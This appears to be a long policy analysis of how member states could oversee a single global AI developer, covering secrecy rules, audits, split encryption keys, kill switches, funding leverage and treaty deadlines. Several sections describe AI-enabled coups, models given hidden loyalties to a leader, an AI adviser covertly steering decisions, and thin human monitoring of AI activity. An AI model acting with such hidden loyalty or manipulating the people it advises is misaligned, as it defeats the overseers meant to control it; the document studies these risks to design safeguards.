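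Courts do not always catch unjustified claims of secrecy. In 1953 the US Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold a report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians killed in it, and the justices did not read the report first. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained very little that looked like a military secret. The EU's judges in the Kadi case were right to insist on seeing secret evidence themselves.

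An AI developer would often have both safety and embarrassment as motives for secrecy. Suppose staff discover that a model already in use can help an amateur make a pathogen, and that they skipped the test that would have shown this before release. A report on the discovery would contain dangerous details, but it would also reveal the scandal of the skipped test. A manager who classified the whole report might sincerely believe they did so only for safety.

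Secrecy does harm even when everybody involved is honest. Much of the published evidence for METR's findings about Anthropic was redacted, and secrecy also hampered METR's earlier study of four companies. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, recalls that METR had to justify each question in advance by linking it to a particular risk, which left no room to discover a danger nobody had thought of. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss the answers. When the group could talk to other experts, it heard many new considerations. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgements that outsiders cannot examine.

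### Legislators with security clearances

Governments have often tried to keep secret programs accountable by letting a few elected politicians see the secrets. The most powerful example was the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1946–1977). It had nine senators and nine representatives, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". Some members served for more than 20 years and came to know the subject better than many of the officials they questioned. In 1957 the committee held public hearings on radioactive fallout, which gave Americans much information that the Commission had been slow to provide.

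But the committee also wanted more atomic energy. Its members pressed the Commission to develop the hydrogen bomb and to build power reactors faster, and tended to treat critics of reactor safety as a nuisance. Other members of Congress had not seen the same papers, so they could seldom contradict the committee. By the 1970s many people thought that the committee and the Commission were on the same side. Congress split up the Commission in 1974, partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and abolished the committee three years later.

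An AI treaty could reduce this danger by limiting how long assembly members serve on a cleared committee and reserving some seats for opponents of the developer. Committee members would also need expert staff. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller learned of a secret American surveillance programme but could not discuss it with his advisers. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not properly evaluate the programme, but he could do little else besides keep a sealed copy of the letter.

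The European Parliament has weaker access. The EU's regulation on documents requires the Commission and the Council to inform Parliament about sensitive papers under agreed arrangements, and only a handful of members may read the most secret ones on defence. In January 2021 the Commission let members read a vaccine contract with CureVac in a closed room. They had less than an hour, and the Commission had blacked out passages many of them wanted to see. An organization that gives access on these terms can claim to have consulted parliament while telling members little.

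### A reviewer and a release date

Politicians with security clearances could oversee the developer's secrets better if someone else checked whether the information needed to be secret. In the United States, a panel of senior officials hears appeals when an agency refuses to declassify a document. The panel has released most of the documents it has ruled on, at least in part. This suggests that agencies withhold too much, but it doesn't show that most American secrets are unjustified, because requesters choose which refusals to appeal.

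An independent reviewer for a global AI developer could get better evidence by checking a random sample of withheld records. If one in ten were wrongly classified, a sample of 50 would include at least one error 99.5 percent of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup>). The reviewer could publish the error rate without revealing the records' contents, and outsiders would know roughly how far to trust the developer's labels. To correct mistakes, the reviewer would also need the power to order records released, after a short delay so that the developer could appeal to a judge.

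When documents have fixed release dates, they become public without anyone having to request them. The EU's exceptions to public access expire after 30 years at most, though those for privacy, commercial interests and sensitive documents can last longer. The World Bank opens some documents after five, ten or 20 years (McIntosh, 2017, *World Bank Simplifies Process for Access Decisions*), but its board can keep some of them closed. Such periods are useful to historians, but at an AI developer the people responsible for a bad decision would have retired long before the public heard of it.

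Many security researchers who find a flaw in software give its maker 90 days to repair it and then publish. The developer could follow this practice for most incidents and publish as soon as it had fixed the fault. Secrecy about anything more dangerous could lapse each year unless the reviewer renewed it. The findings about encryption might then stay secret until most users had switched to the new standards, while instructions for making a pathogen might stay secret indefinitely.

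### Who could see which records

The table sorts five kinds of records according to these ideas. "Cleared overseers" are council delegates, judges and a few assembly members with security clearances, along with their expert staff.

| Record | Public | Cleared overseers | Inspectors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model spec | The full text and every change | Nothing further | Nothing further |
| Voting records | Each member's vote, with a short delay for security matters | Security votes at once | Nothing further |
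| Safety incidents | A summary within days, and the full report after repair | The full report at once | Details that would let someone repeat an attack |
| Dangerous-capability results | The type of danger, its severity and the date of the test | Scores, test methods and dissenting opinions | Working instructions, such as a recipe or an attack |
| Model weights | Nothing | Proof of where the copies are | Supervised tests, without taking a copy |

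The developer should publish the entire model spec, because a secret addition could change whom the AI serves. Publishing it would help some users find gaps in the rules, but they would find many of these anyway by experimenting.

Dangerous-capability results are harder to classify as public or secret. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had announced a "critical" level of hacking ability in its Astra model, and would at first limit the strongest of these abilities to trusted testers. So a developer can publish how dangerous a model is without showing anyone how to misuse it. Sometimes even naming the type of danger would reveal too much, and the reviewer could then approve a vaguer notice. Model weights should have no automatic release date, because nobody can predict when a model will become harmless.

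### A closed facility or open research

MAGIC would keep far more secret than this. Its research would be thoroughly vetted before being shared with other researchers, even those in member states. Hausenloy and colleagues' reason is that MAGIC might learn how to get the same abilities from a smaller model, and somebody could apply that method to the largest existing models to make them much more capable. They concede that suppressing research could slow progress on safety, which would probably benefit from a variety of approaches. It would also leave member states paying for work that their own experts could not judge.

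The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes the opposite. Under Plan A, its recommended course, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence and make AI research public. The plan would keep dozens of companies in several countries instead of creating a monopoly. Anyone could read nearly all of their code and results, and could buy computing time to run experiments on unfinished models.

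The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* divides the information in research data centres among three databases. The first holds model weights, some training data and other sensitive material, and no human can look inside it directly. The second holds everything else, including code and the AI systems' written reasoning, but only people inside the security boundary can use it. Anyone outside can request material from the second database, and anything released goes into the third, which is public.

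A limit of about one megabyte per second on all outgoing data makes it harder to steal a model's weights. If the weights took up 10 terabytes, a thief who used the entire connection would need about 116 days, and one who hid the theft in 1 percent of the traffic would need about 32 years. Everyone could also inspect a copy of the traffic.

Openness on this scale would let thousands of people look for cheating, whereas MAGIC would rely on a few. It would also make it much harder to give a model a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person or group, because outsiders could trace each step of its training. The plan acknowledges that researchers might avoid tests whose results would make their company look bad. It also gives a very rough estimate of how many new algorithms would leak to outsiders: 67 percent under full transparency, 47 percent if researchers worked inside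 a security boundary and auditors published edited reports, and 14 percent if researchers could not leave or communicate at all.

If these guesses are roughly right, ordinary secrecy achieves little, because people still remember what they learned when they go home. Getting down to 14 percent would require confining scientists in a way few would accept. MAGIC would let its scientists leave under secrecy agreements, so it might leak more than its designers hope.

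Full transparency would still be riskier for a global AI developer than for the companies in Plan A. Better algorithms let people train a stronger model with the same computing power, so each published improvement would make the legal limit on outside training less effective. Cotra likes the idea of full transparency but doubts that the United States would willingly give up so much of its lead over China.

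A treaty could set different disclosure rules for the material that shapes a model's behaviour and the methods that make it efficient. The developer could publish the training data and instructions that teach a model whom to obey and what to refuse, after removing personal information and dangerous recipes. Only inspectors and cleared researchers would see the methods that save computing power. The separation would be imperfect because the same code often affects both behaviour and efficiency. Someone could also use the unpublished part to give the model a hidden loyalty, so inspectors would have to check that part especially carefully.

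## Technical locks and capture through the AI itself

Courts, councils and inspectors depend on other people to carry out their decisions. If a council dismissed the head of a global AI developer, somebody would have to cancel the head's passwords, and the staff would have to take orders from a successor. In most organizations the staff would do so, because few employees want to break the law for a dismissed boss. But if AI systems did most of the work and still obeyed the former head, the dismissal might have no effect.

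### How AI could replace human cooperation

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, notes that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and officials to run the government. A leader who demands something outrageous may therefore find too few people willing to help. The paper argues that this protection would weaken once AI surpassed the best human experts in fields such as hacking, weapons design and strategy.

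Leaders could then replace their employees with AI systems that follow one person's orders. This could begin without anyone intending it. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company trains AI to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits, but managers persuade the company that these would slow the work. The company ends up with AI systems that will do things most engineers would have refused.

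A leader with such a workforce could order it to give the next model a secret loyalty. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successor, and so on, until governments and armies were using models that secretly served the leader. An army that tested a model carefully before buying it might be too late, because the loyalty could have been introduced several generations earlier.

Leaders could also keep the strongest models for themselves, citing security. They would then get better advice on law, strategy and persuasion than the council meant to supervise them. A model secretly loyal to the leaders could widen this gap by giving its best help only to them.

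Davidson and colleagues see a serious risk of secret loyalties even with several competing companies, but a much higher one with a single project. No outsider would know enough to find a secret loyalty, and the project's own AI could not reliably audit itself. Governments would also have no other supplier whose models could monitor the project's.

Most of their examples involve seizing a country by force, but the head of a global AI developer might need to do much less. A dismissed head could stay in control just by keeping the data centres running while the member states argued about what to do.

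### The first project as a world government

Forethought's paper on world government raises a similar worry without assuming that anyone breaks the rules. If developers learn to make AI reliably follow a model spec, somebody has to write the spec, settle unclear cases and approve changes. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then control the AI and any systems it went on to build. If AGI quickly led to AI far beyond human ability, the board might become too powerful for anyone outside to overrule. Others would then regain power only if the board chose to hand it back, for example by giving governments the model weights.

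How likely this is depends on the jump in capability. The jump would have to be fast, so that others had no time to react, and sustained, because a short burst might leave the project only slightly ahead. It would also have to be concentrated, meaning that the project could achieve it without outside suppliers or partners.

The type of organization also affects how easily outsiders can restrain the developer. A government can take over a company on its territory. Other countries can threaten a government that runs its own project, or stop selling it chip-making equipment. A consortium of governments would be harder to restrain from outside, because it would have more military power and might include the whole chip supply chain. The countries that could have restrained a national project would be inside the consortium, so most of the restraint would have to come from checks between members.

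### What the evidence supports

The best-supported premise is that AI can replace much of a developer's staff. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI writes more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its software. AI led under 1 percent of the company's AI research in February 2026 and 26 percent in August, with people supervising and approving the results. People still set the broad direction and decide whether to train or release a model. The companies expect AI to be able to run the whole process in 2027 or 2028.

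Human supervision of AI is already limited. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that this is at most about one in a million of all records. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that people had to review, it would take them almost two years at this rate, although a company would presumably add reviewers in an emergency.

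This shows that fewer people would be able to notice or refuse an improper order, though it doesn't show that the AI is loyal to a chief executive.

The evidence on secret loyalties is more limited. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that outside questioning mostly missed a loyalty planted in small models, while checking the training data found it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes how, in July 2025, the widely used model Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this, so it was not a secret loyalty in the usual sense, but it shows roughly what one might look like. The idea that a loyalty could pass undetected through several generations of frontier models remains conjecture, and researchers don't know whether current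 methods could produce a model that looks for ways to help its master in every situation.

Companies already have a mild form of exclusive access, because they use their most capable models internally before anyone else can. But many employees share that access, and the coup argument applies only if it shrinks to a few people.

The conditions for a world government have the weakest support:

- **Fast.** METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is evidence of some acceleration. But AI was mainly assisting researchers and could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, according to a summary by Globaia. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI able to design its own successor does not exist yet and is not inevitable, though it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.
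- **Sustained.** New ideas tend to get harder to find, which slows research down. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, an economic model, finds that automation can offset this in two ways: advances in one field speed up research in others, and a richer economy pays for more research. The model gives a condition for explosive growth but cannot show that the real economy meets it. Good measurements would help, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that existing data come mainly from benchmarks and may not reflect automation in practice.
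- **Concentrated.** The United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Abecassis and colleagues. But Forethought's plan leaves out Taiwan, which makes most of the most advanced chips, as a founder. The project would therefore depend on an outside supplier unless better software alone could produce the jump.

A global AI developer could escape its overseers without fully meeting any of these conditions. A head who had been dismissed would mainly need AI that could run the organization without its staff, and evidence that AI could do this is growing quickly.

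### A model spec that bars personal loyalty

The simplest safeguard is to write into the model spec that the AI must not serve any one person or country. Forethought's draft treaty gives this as an example of a limit members could vote to place on the spec. Davidson and colleagues would add that AI systems must follow the law and refuse to help anyone bypass security or create a secret loyalty. They also suggest having the AI alert independent overseers if someone asks it to help with a coup.

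These rules are hard to apply when people disagree about who is in charge. Suppose the council votes to dismiss the head, and the head says the vote was invalid because too few members were present. Both sides then tell the AI to obey the law. Davidson and colleagues consider several ways of settling such cases and find a danger in each. If the AI follows what the spec's writers meant, those writers gain hidden power. If it always obeys a committee of interpreters, the committee could stage a coup itself. If it relies on its own reading of the text, someone may find a loophole.

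A treaty could avoid part of the problem by specifying what the AI should do during a dispute. The AI could continue routine services, refuse to train new models or move model weights, and wait for a ruling from a named court. Either side could then cause a delay by inventing a dispute, so the court would have to rule within days.

Written rules also do nothing about an AI's undisclosed loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Joe Kwon and colleagues (2026), argues that governance and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties stated openly in a spec, but secret ones need technical solutions.

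### Audits for secret loyalties

Auditors therefore need to examine how a model was built as well as how it answers questions. Davidson and colleagues want them to see the training data, the code, the model's internals, and records of who changed what. Separate teams of people should control different stages of training, even once AI could do all of it, so that nobody can shape a model alone.

A digital fingerprint, a short number calculated from the model's weights, would help show that nobody had altered the model later. Changing even one weight would produce a different number. If each member state kept a copy of the fingerprint, its experts could check that the model in use was the one the auditors had approved. But a matching fingerprint only shows that the model has not changed, so it would not reveal a secret loyalty that the model already had when the auditors approved it.

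It also matters who the auditors work for. Foundation for American Innovation's *Conflict of Interest* points out that the US bodies able to evaluate frontier models all belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to check models for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but not for loyalty to the executive itself. An inspectorate whose budget depended on the developer's most powerful member might likewise fail to check for loyalty to that member.

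An international project has an advantage over a national one in finding hidden loyalties in its AI. American and Japanese auditors, for example, would each have every reason to look for a loyalty to the other's government. If each founding country could send its own team, at least one team would be motivated to find almost any national loyalty. A loyalty to the developer's head would be easier to miss, since no government is that person's natural rival. The online essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a developer's leaders are unusually well placed to create such a loyalty, partly because their own jobs will be among the last that AI replaces.

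### Equal access for overseers

Even honest overseers could lose an argument with a project leader who had much better AI advice. Davidson and colleagues propose giving auditors, legislators from all parties and trusted foreign officials the same access to models as the project's leaders. They would share the models' skills in areas such as strategic planning widely, but military skills only under close supervision, because each additional user might misuse or leak them. Overseers would also need enough computing power, since a leader who could run a million copies of a model would have a large advantage over an auditor who could run ten.

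Equal access would not help if the model were biased towards the head. Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial in which an AI adviser had secret instructions to favour one option, and the people it advised chose that option 86 percent of the time. Some of them would presumably have chosen it anyway, but the result is worrying for a council that gets its technical advice from the developer's own model. Today, delegates could check that advice against another company's model, but under a monopoly the alternatives would be older or weaker.

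The council could at least test its own judgment. American airport security projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays to see how many they catch. Pistillo and colleagues suggest a similar test for decisions that companies reserve for people. Inspectors could occasionally send the council a proposal with a serious flaw and record whether the delegates rejected it. If they approved most of the flawed proposals, the council's formal power over real ones would provide little protection.

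### Splitting the key to the model weights

Some safeguards are designed to make an act impossible without several governments' help. Forethought suggests encrypting the model weights and dividing control among the nine founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

Threshold secret sharing, a cryptographic method known since 1979, could divide the key that decrypts the AI's weights into shares. A set number of shares together would reveal the key, and any smaller number would reveal nothing about it.

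Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The person splitting the key draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each of the three one point on it. The first gets (1, 10), the second (2, 13) and the third (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One person alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

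To require six shares, replace the line with a curve whose equation contains six unknown numbers, one of which is the key:

*y* = key + *ax* + *bx*<sup>2</sup> + *cx*<sup>3</sup> + *dx*<sup>4</sup> + *ex*<sup>5</sup>

Six points are enough to work out all six numbers, while five leave every possible key open. Real systems use a special kind of whole-number arithmetic to make sure of this. Each of the nine founders would hold one point.

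Decryption would require six of the nine founders' shares, so any four founders could block it by refusing to use theirs. The United States would need five partners to decrypt the weights. Any six of the other eight founders could decrypt them without the United States, although they would still need computers to run the model. If three shares were lost, the weights could still be decrypted, but losing a fourth would make them permanently unreadable.

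The United States would have 52 percent of the equity in this project and might object to having the same share of the key as New Zealand. The founders could give the United States extra key shares and raise the number required.

| US shares | Total shares | Shares needed | Partners the US needs | Founders needed to proceed without the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
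| 3 | 11 | 8 | 5 | All 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 9 | 5 | Impossible |

In every row, any four of the smaller founders could still block decryption. Three American shares might be a reasonable compromise, because the others could then act without the United States only if they all agreed.

The main weakness of a split key is that it protects a model only in storage. A computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a model that serves hospitals runs all day. If a dispute broke out six months after the founders had unlocked it, their shares of the key would give them no control over the copies already running. A newly trained model would also exist in usable form before anyone encrypted it. The founders could have the machines delete their working copies unless approval was renewed every month, but this would depend on the machines and the people who maintain them.

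### Kill switches

Stopping a running model would require a kill switch. Forethought's plan would put one in every data centre and give the leaders of all the founding countries access to it. This is meant to keep the United States from taking over the data centres once the project has built AGI.

If any one founder could use the switch alone, accidents and threats would be a problem. Suppose each of the nine independently had a 2 percent chance a year of shutting everything down by mistake or to win a dispute. The chance that at least one would do so is about 17 percent a year (1 − 0.98<sup>9</sup>). Requiring two founders to act together would lower the risk, since the chance that two or more would do so in the same year is only about 1.3 percent. But two governments would take longer to agree in a real emergency. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*,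 mentions a flexible version in which a set number of key-holders could together disable important AI hardware.

Separate switches for training and services would reduce the harm from a mistake. Any one founder could be allowed to pause the training of new models for a few days, since a short delay would rarely hurt anyone. Turning off services that hospitals depend on could require several founders to agree.

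The most basic limit is that a signal from Berlin can stop a machine in Virginia only if the equipment there responds to it, and whoever controls the building controls the equipment. This is a serious weakness in a switch meant to stop the United States from seizing data centres on American soil. The other founders could still turn off the half of the computing power that is outside the United States, and they would quickly learn that something was wrong if a switch did not work.

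The two locks are stronger together because, if a kill switch did stop the machines and they kept no decrypted copy, restarting them would require the founders' shares of the key. The founders should also decide beforehand what to do if both locks failed. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a centralized American project to have detailed response plans for several crises, including an internal power grab. A plan for an international project could list which officials each government would recognize and which payments and supplies it would stop.

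### Several developers instead of one

Since each of these safeguards can fail, some researchers would prefer not to have a single developer. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good. Forethought has seen no plan that comes close to explaining what would stop a single project from ignoring its checks once it had huge power. Competing companies also have to sell good AI to outsiders to survive, while a monopoly could withdraw access whenever its policy changed.

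Forethought's later note on an international project leans the other way, also tentatively. The two do not quite contradict each other, because the earlier paper was mainly about a project closely tied to the US government, while "Intelsat for AGI" would give other democracies some control.

Supporters of a single developer reply that competing companies race each other, which also gives them a reason to remove people from the process. At Anthropic, sessions with its Claude models spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for human input, according to a company report that Pistillo and colleagues quote, so without the waiting they would take a fifth of the time. A company under pressure will find that speedup hard to resist. Competition could therefore also lead to the loss of human cooperation, which makes a coup easier.

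Forethought's earlier paper answers that regulation could slow a race between Western companies, and that rivals have an incentive to expose one another's unsafe products. It also argues that a merger might intensify the race with China. This answer is plausible, but it depends on governments passing and enforcing strict rules, which they have mostly not done so far.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence, is meant to keep many developers while avoiding a race between them. In its scenario, the deal begins in 2029 and the delay lasts until 2040. The deal relies partly on deterrence through "mutually assured compute destruction", in which a country that broke the agreement could expect to lose its AI computing power. This spreads the power to stop AI development as well as the power to carry it out. However, a false alarm could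 lead to an attack. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, an online discussion, a defender of the plan accepts that the two governments could later switch to a more authoritarian version, but replies that the same is true of the alternatives.

Bostrom would instead let people and governments around the world buy shares in one or more AI companies, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any single country. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and 1 if one person has everything, to compare this with a nationalized American project. He estimates about 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership and 0.96 for the American project, in which about 96 percent of humanity would own nothing. By the same method, a project owned equally by all the citizens of Forethought's nine founding countries would score about 0.91, so wide shareholding has no clear advantage over that.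 Shareholders would also face the same problem as a council if the company's AI obeyed only its chief executive. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several.

A treaty could also license two or three developers and hold them to the same limits on training. Each could audit the others' models, and governments could buy from more than one. Some racing would return, but the treaty could reduce it by making all of them wait whenever one reached a dangerous new capability. This would work only while the developers stayed close in capability, because a company a year behind might no longer be able to find what the leader had hidden in its models.

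## Money, territory and expiry dates: what could compel obedience

Suppose member states set up a single developer, and its head ignores a council vote or a court judgment. Treaty organizations rarely have officers who can enforce such decisions, so the members' leverage would be whatever the developer still needed from them. That could be their money, their territory or, if the treaty expired on a fixed date, their agreement to a new one.

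### Withheld contributions at the UN

UN members owe compulsory dues, called assessed contributions. The United States owes the largest share, 22 percent of the regular budget. On September 30, 2026, it was $1.31 billion behind on that budget and $2.95 billion behind on peacekeeping, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026). Part of the peacekeeping debt is old, because in 1994 Congress capped American payments below the rate the UN charges. But the Trump administration also paid the UN nothing in 2025 while demanding reforms, according to the Associated Press' *US to pay $850 million of $5 billion owed to United Nations* (2026).

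The UN coped by borrowing from its own reserves. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a commentary by a financial controller, lists the emergency loans of autumn 2025: $250 million to meet the September payroll, then $226.9 million from a special account and $130 million from closed tribunals. The UN also abolished 2,900 posts and asked its peacekeeping missions to send home a quarter of their troops and police.

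An old accounting rule made the shortage worse. The UN had to credit unspent money to its members at the end of each budget period, even when members had never paid that money. In June 2026 the General Assembly suspended this practice for a four-year trial. Without the change, the UN would have given up $420 million in January 2027, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026).

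The United States got some of what it wanted. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Yeo (2026) described the $270 million cut to the UN's 2026 budget as the largest in the organization's history. American diplomats then set nine conditions for paying more, including a pension overhaul and steps against Chinese influence (Reuters, *US conditions for paying U.N. dues include China curbs*, 2026). Secretary-General Guterres called the debt "non-negotiable". In September the United States paid $827 million, which removed the risk of losing its vote in the General Assembly. Under the UN Charter, a member can lose that vote once it owes two full years of dues.

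Earlier campaigns had narrower aims. In 1985 Congress held back 20 percent of American dues to the UN to obtain weighted voting on the budget, according to the Global Policy Forum. The UN never adopted weighted voting, but it agreed the next year to seek consensus on budgets, which gave large contributors more influence. In 1994 Congress withheld money until the UN had an independent inspector, and the General Assembly created the internal oversight office, OIOS, that summer. The Helms-Biden agreement, a 1999 law, released $819 million in stages as the UN met American conditions. One result was a lower American share of the budget.

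The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that favours withholding UN funding, argues that it works when the United States has a specific objective, ties the money to it and negotiates with other governments. The creation of OIOS fits this description better than the recent arrears do, since Washington openly labels only about $153 million of the more than $4 billion as "policy-based withholdings" (KSL's *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt*). The arrears have also not yet secured the written agreements Congress wanted, which would give American auditors access to the financial data of each organization it funds. By June 2026 no UN body had signed one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026).

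These cases are weak evidence that money could enforce a council's vote, because in each one a single rich member was pursuing its own aims, sometimes against the majority. A country that pays 0.1 percent of the budget would achieve little by withholding its share. In 1985 the Swedish prime minister, Olof Palme, proposed limiting any one country's share to 10 percent, which would have made the UN less dependent on the United States, but the limit stayed at 25 percent until 2000.

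Withholding is also slow. The UN was still operating in autumn 2026, well over a year after American payments had stopped.

### A developer with its own income

A global AI developer could last much longer. Suppose it spends $10 billion a month and has $60 billion in reserve. If members cover 80 percent of its costs and all of them stop paying, it loses $8 billion a month and runs out of money after seven and a half months, which would still be long enough to finish a dangerous project. If sales of AI services cover 80 percent and members only the rest, it can continue for two and a half years. Once sales cover all its costs, it doesn't need the members' money.

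Under Forethought's plan, members would buy equity instead of paying annual dues, and the project would sell some of that equity in stages to finance successive training runs. Investors would therefore have the most influence just before each sale. Once the project became profitable, it would pay its investors, and the developer could threaten to withhold a government's dividend.

Governments would still have some financial power, because they regulate the banks through which customers would pay. A treaty could require all the developer's revenue to go into an account at a member state's central bank, which would release one month's costs at a time with the council's approval. This would restore much of the control that annual dues give governments. But the developer could respond to a freeze by cutting off service to hospitals and companies in the country that holds the account. It could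 also run its data centres for weeks without paying the bills, and its AI systems would need no salaries.

Member countries that make chips or chip-making machines could refuse to supply more of them. Forethought lists this among the threats that could bring the United States into an international project, and the same countries could later use it against the project. Cutting off supply would slow development of the next generation of models but leave the current one running.

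### What a host state can do

An organization needs land, electricity and permission for its staff to enter the country. A headquarters agreement is a treaty in which the host state promises these things and limits its own power over the site. Under the UN's 1947 agreement with the United States, American officials may not enter the New York headquarters on official business without the secretary-general's consent. The United States must also do what it can to keep the site supplied with electricity and water.

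The host country can still obstruct an organisation without entering its premises. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, who was due to address the UN General Assembly. The Assembly moved the debate to Geneva and heard him there about two weeks later. An AI developer could not move its data centres that quickly.

A host can also take the whole site. In 1956 a largely French and British company ran the Suez Canal under an agreement with Egypt that had 12 years left. On July 26 President Gamal Abdel Nasser announced that Egypt was nationalizing the company, and Egyptian officials occupied its offices that evening. Britain, France and Israel invaded in the autumn but withdrew under American and UN pressure. Egypt kept the canal, and the shareholders eventually received compensation. The company's legal rights, though not those of a treaty organization,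 protected its owners' money much better than their control.

An AI treaty that copied the UN's headquarters agreement would protect a disobedient head of the developer, because the police could not enter a data centre without the head's consent. The treaty should require the council's consent instead. It could also oblige each host country to cut off a data centre's electricity when the council orders it.

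### Half the computers in the United States

Forethought would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding states. The draft treaty would allow a single country to host the entire non-US half. Each host would physically control the machines on its territory. It could shut them down, which would be a check on the developer, but it could also seize them.

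Every host government would have to act to stop the developer completely, but any one of them could seize enough machines to continue the work itself. If Washington cut off the American half of the machines, the developer's head could keep using the other half, and a given training run would take about twice as long. If Washington instead seized the American half, it could train models at the same reduced speed. If the machines were spread equally over nine countries, a government that seized its share would have only a ninth of them, and the same run would take nine times as long. But nine governments would then have to act to stop the developer completely.

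This calculation understates the danger from the United States, because American companies would own many other data centres. A government that seized the model weights could run them there, so where the weights are kept matters more than who hosts most of the machines. Forethought's kill switches and split key are meant for this case. The smaller founders could also ask to keep each new model out of the United States until the council had approved it, though the US government would probably refuse.

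Members' power to shut down the machines they host would work best if the head had quarrelled with Washington, which would have a majority of the votes and host half of the machines. If the head defied the other members with American support, those members could shut down only the half they host.

### Intelsat's two agreements

An expiry date does not need police to enforce it. Intelsat, the satellite organization on which Forethought models its plan, began in 1964 under interim agreements that committed its members to negotiate permanent ones. The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes, its share could never fall below 50.5 percent, and an American company, COMSAT, managed the satellites. According to Forethought's history of Intelsat, other governments accepted these terms partly because they expected to bargain from a stronger position later.

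The talks opened in Washington in February 1969, and the first conference agreed on little more than an agenda and procedures. A committee spent the rest of the year reducing the number of rival proposals. In early 1970 Japan and Australia offered a compromise, which a working group turned into a draft. The members agreed on a text in May 1971, which took effect in February 1973, when two-thirds of them had signed. The new agreements capped the American vote at 40 percent and took management away from COMSAT, with a transition until 1979.

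The expiry clause therefore worked in that the United States, the strongest member, gave up its majority. But the interim terms lasted more than eight years, and the Americans had wanted to extend them. By 1973 Intelsat had chosen its type of satellite and covered the whole world. The Americans cared most about those early choices and had accepted less influence later in exchange for making them.

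American negotiators in 1964 also expected their technical lead to shrink. A government that controlled the first AGI might expect its lead to grow, which would give it much less reason to honour a promise to renegotiate.

### If the talks fail

Forethought's draft treaty is also an interim arrangement. Members would have to make a permanent one within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when the project had reached AGI. The draft does not specify who would appoint the committee, but whoever did could influence the deadline.

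Five years is shorter than Intelsat's interim period but may still be too long. If the project had become a de facto world government by then, it would no longer need the members' agreement when they came to renegotiate. A deadline tied to an earlier event, such as AI doing most of the project's research, would give them a better chance of influencing the terms.

The draft also has no rule for what happens if the members miss the deadline. This matters because a government that prefers the default to any likely compromise can wait for the deadline to pass.

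| What happens if members miss the deadline | Who would gain from delay |
|---|---|
| The interim terms continue | The United States, which keeps 52 percent of the equity, and the developer's head |
| The legal monopoly ends | Any country able to build frontier AI alone, most likely the United States |
| The developer may run existing models but not train new ones | Members that want slower progress, and secret projects outside the treaty |
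| Each founder gets an equal vote | The eight smaller founders |

Intelsat followed the first rule, since the old terms stayed in force throughout the talks. The second rule would frighten the small founders more than the United States, although it sounds like a threat to the developer. The fourth would put the most pressure on the United States, which would therefore be unlikely to sign a treaty containing it.

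The third option looks like the best compromise, because patients and companies would keep their services while everyone who wanted new models would have a reason to negotiate. But it would also let any member able to block an agreement extort the others. UN peacekeeping missions end unless the Security Council renews them, and in February 1999 China vetoed the renewal of a mission in Macedonia, weeks after Macedonia recognized Taiwan. China said the mission was no longer needed, but most observers blamed the veto on the recognition. A treaty could reduce this risk by letting a large majority extend the deadline once, for perhaps six months.

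### An unapproved model

Suppose the head of Forethought's project releases a model to customers without the council's approval. The engineers know beforehand, customers notice within hours, and delegates in Tokyo and Berlin hear of it the same day. If the head instead used the model only inside the project, customers would see nothing, and the council might not find out until the next quarterly report unless an employee spoke up or inspectors were watching the computers.

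The table gives times from comparable cases.

| Step | Who could take it | Time in a comparable case |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Outside evaluators | 11 weeks for METR's study of Anthropic |
| Notice | Experts appointed by a parliament | Less than two months for the Santer Commission |
| Order a halt | Emergency meeting of members | Two days for the UN General Assembly's call for a ceasefire at Suez |
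| Order a halt | Court, by interim order | One day in the LaGrand case, 43 days in the seabed case |
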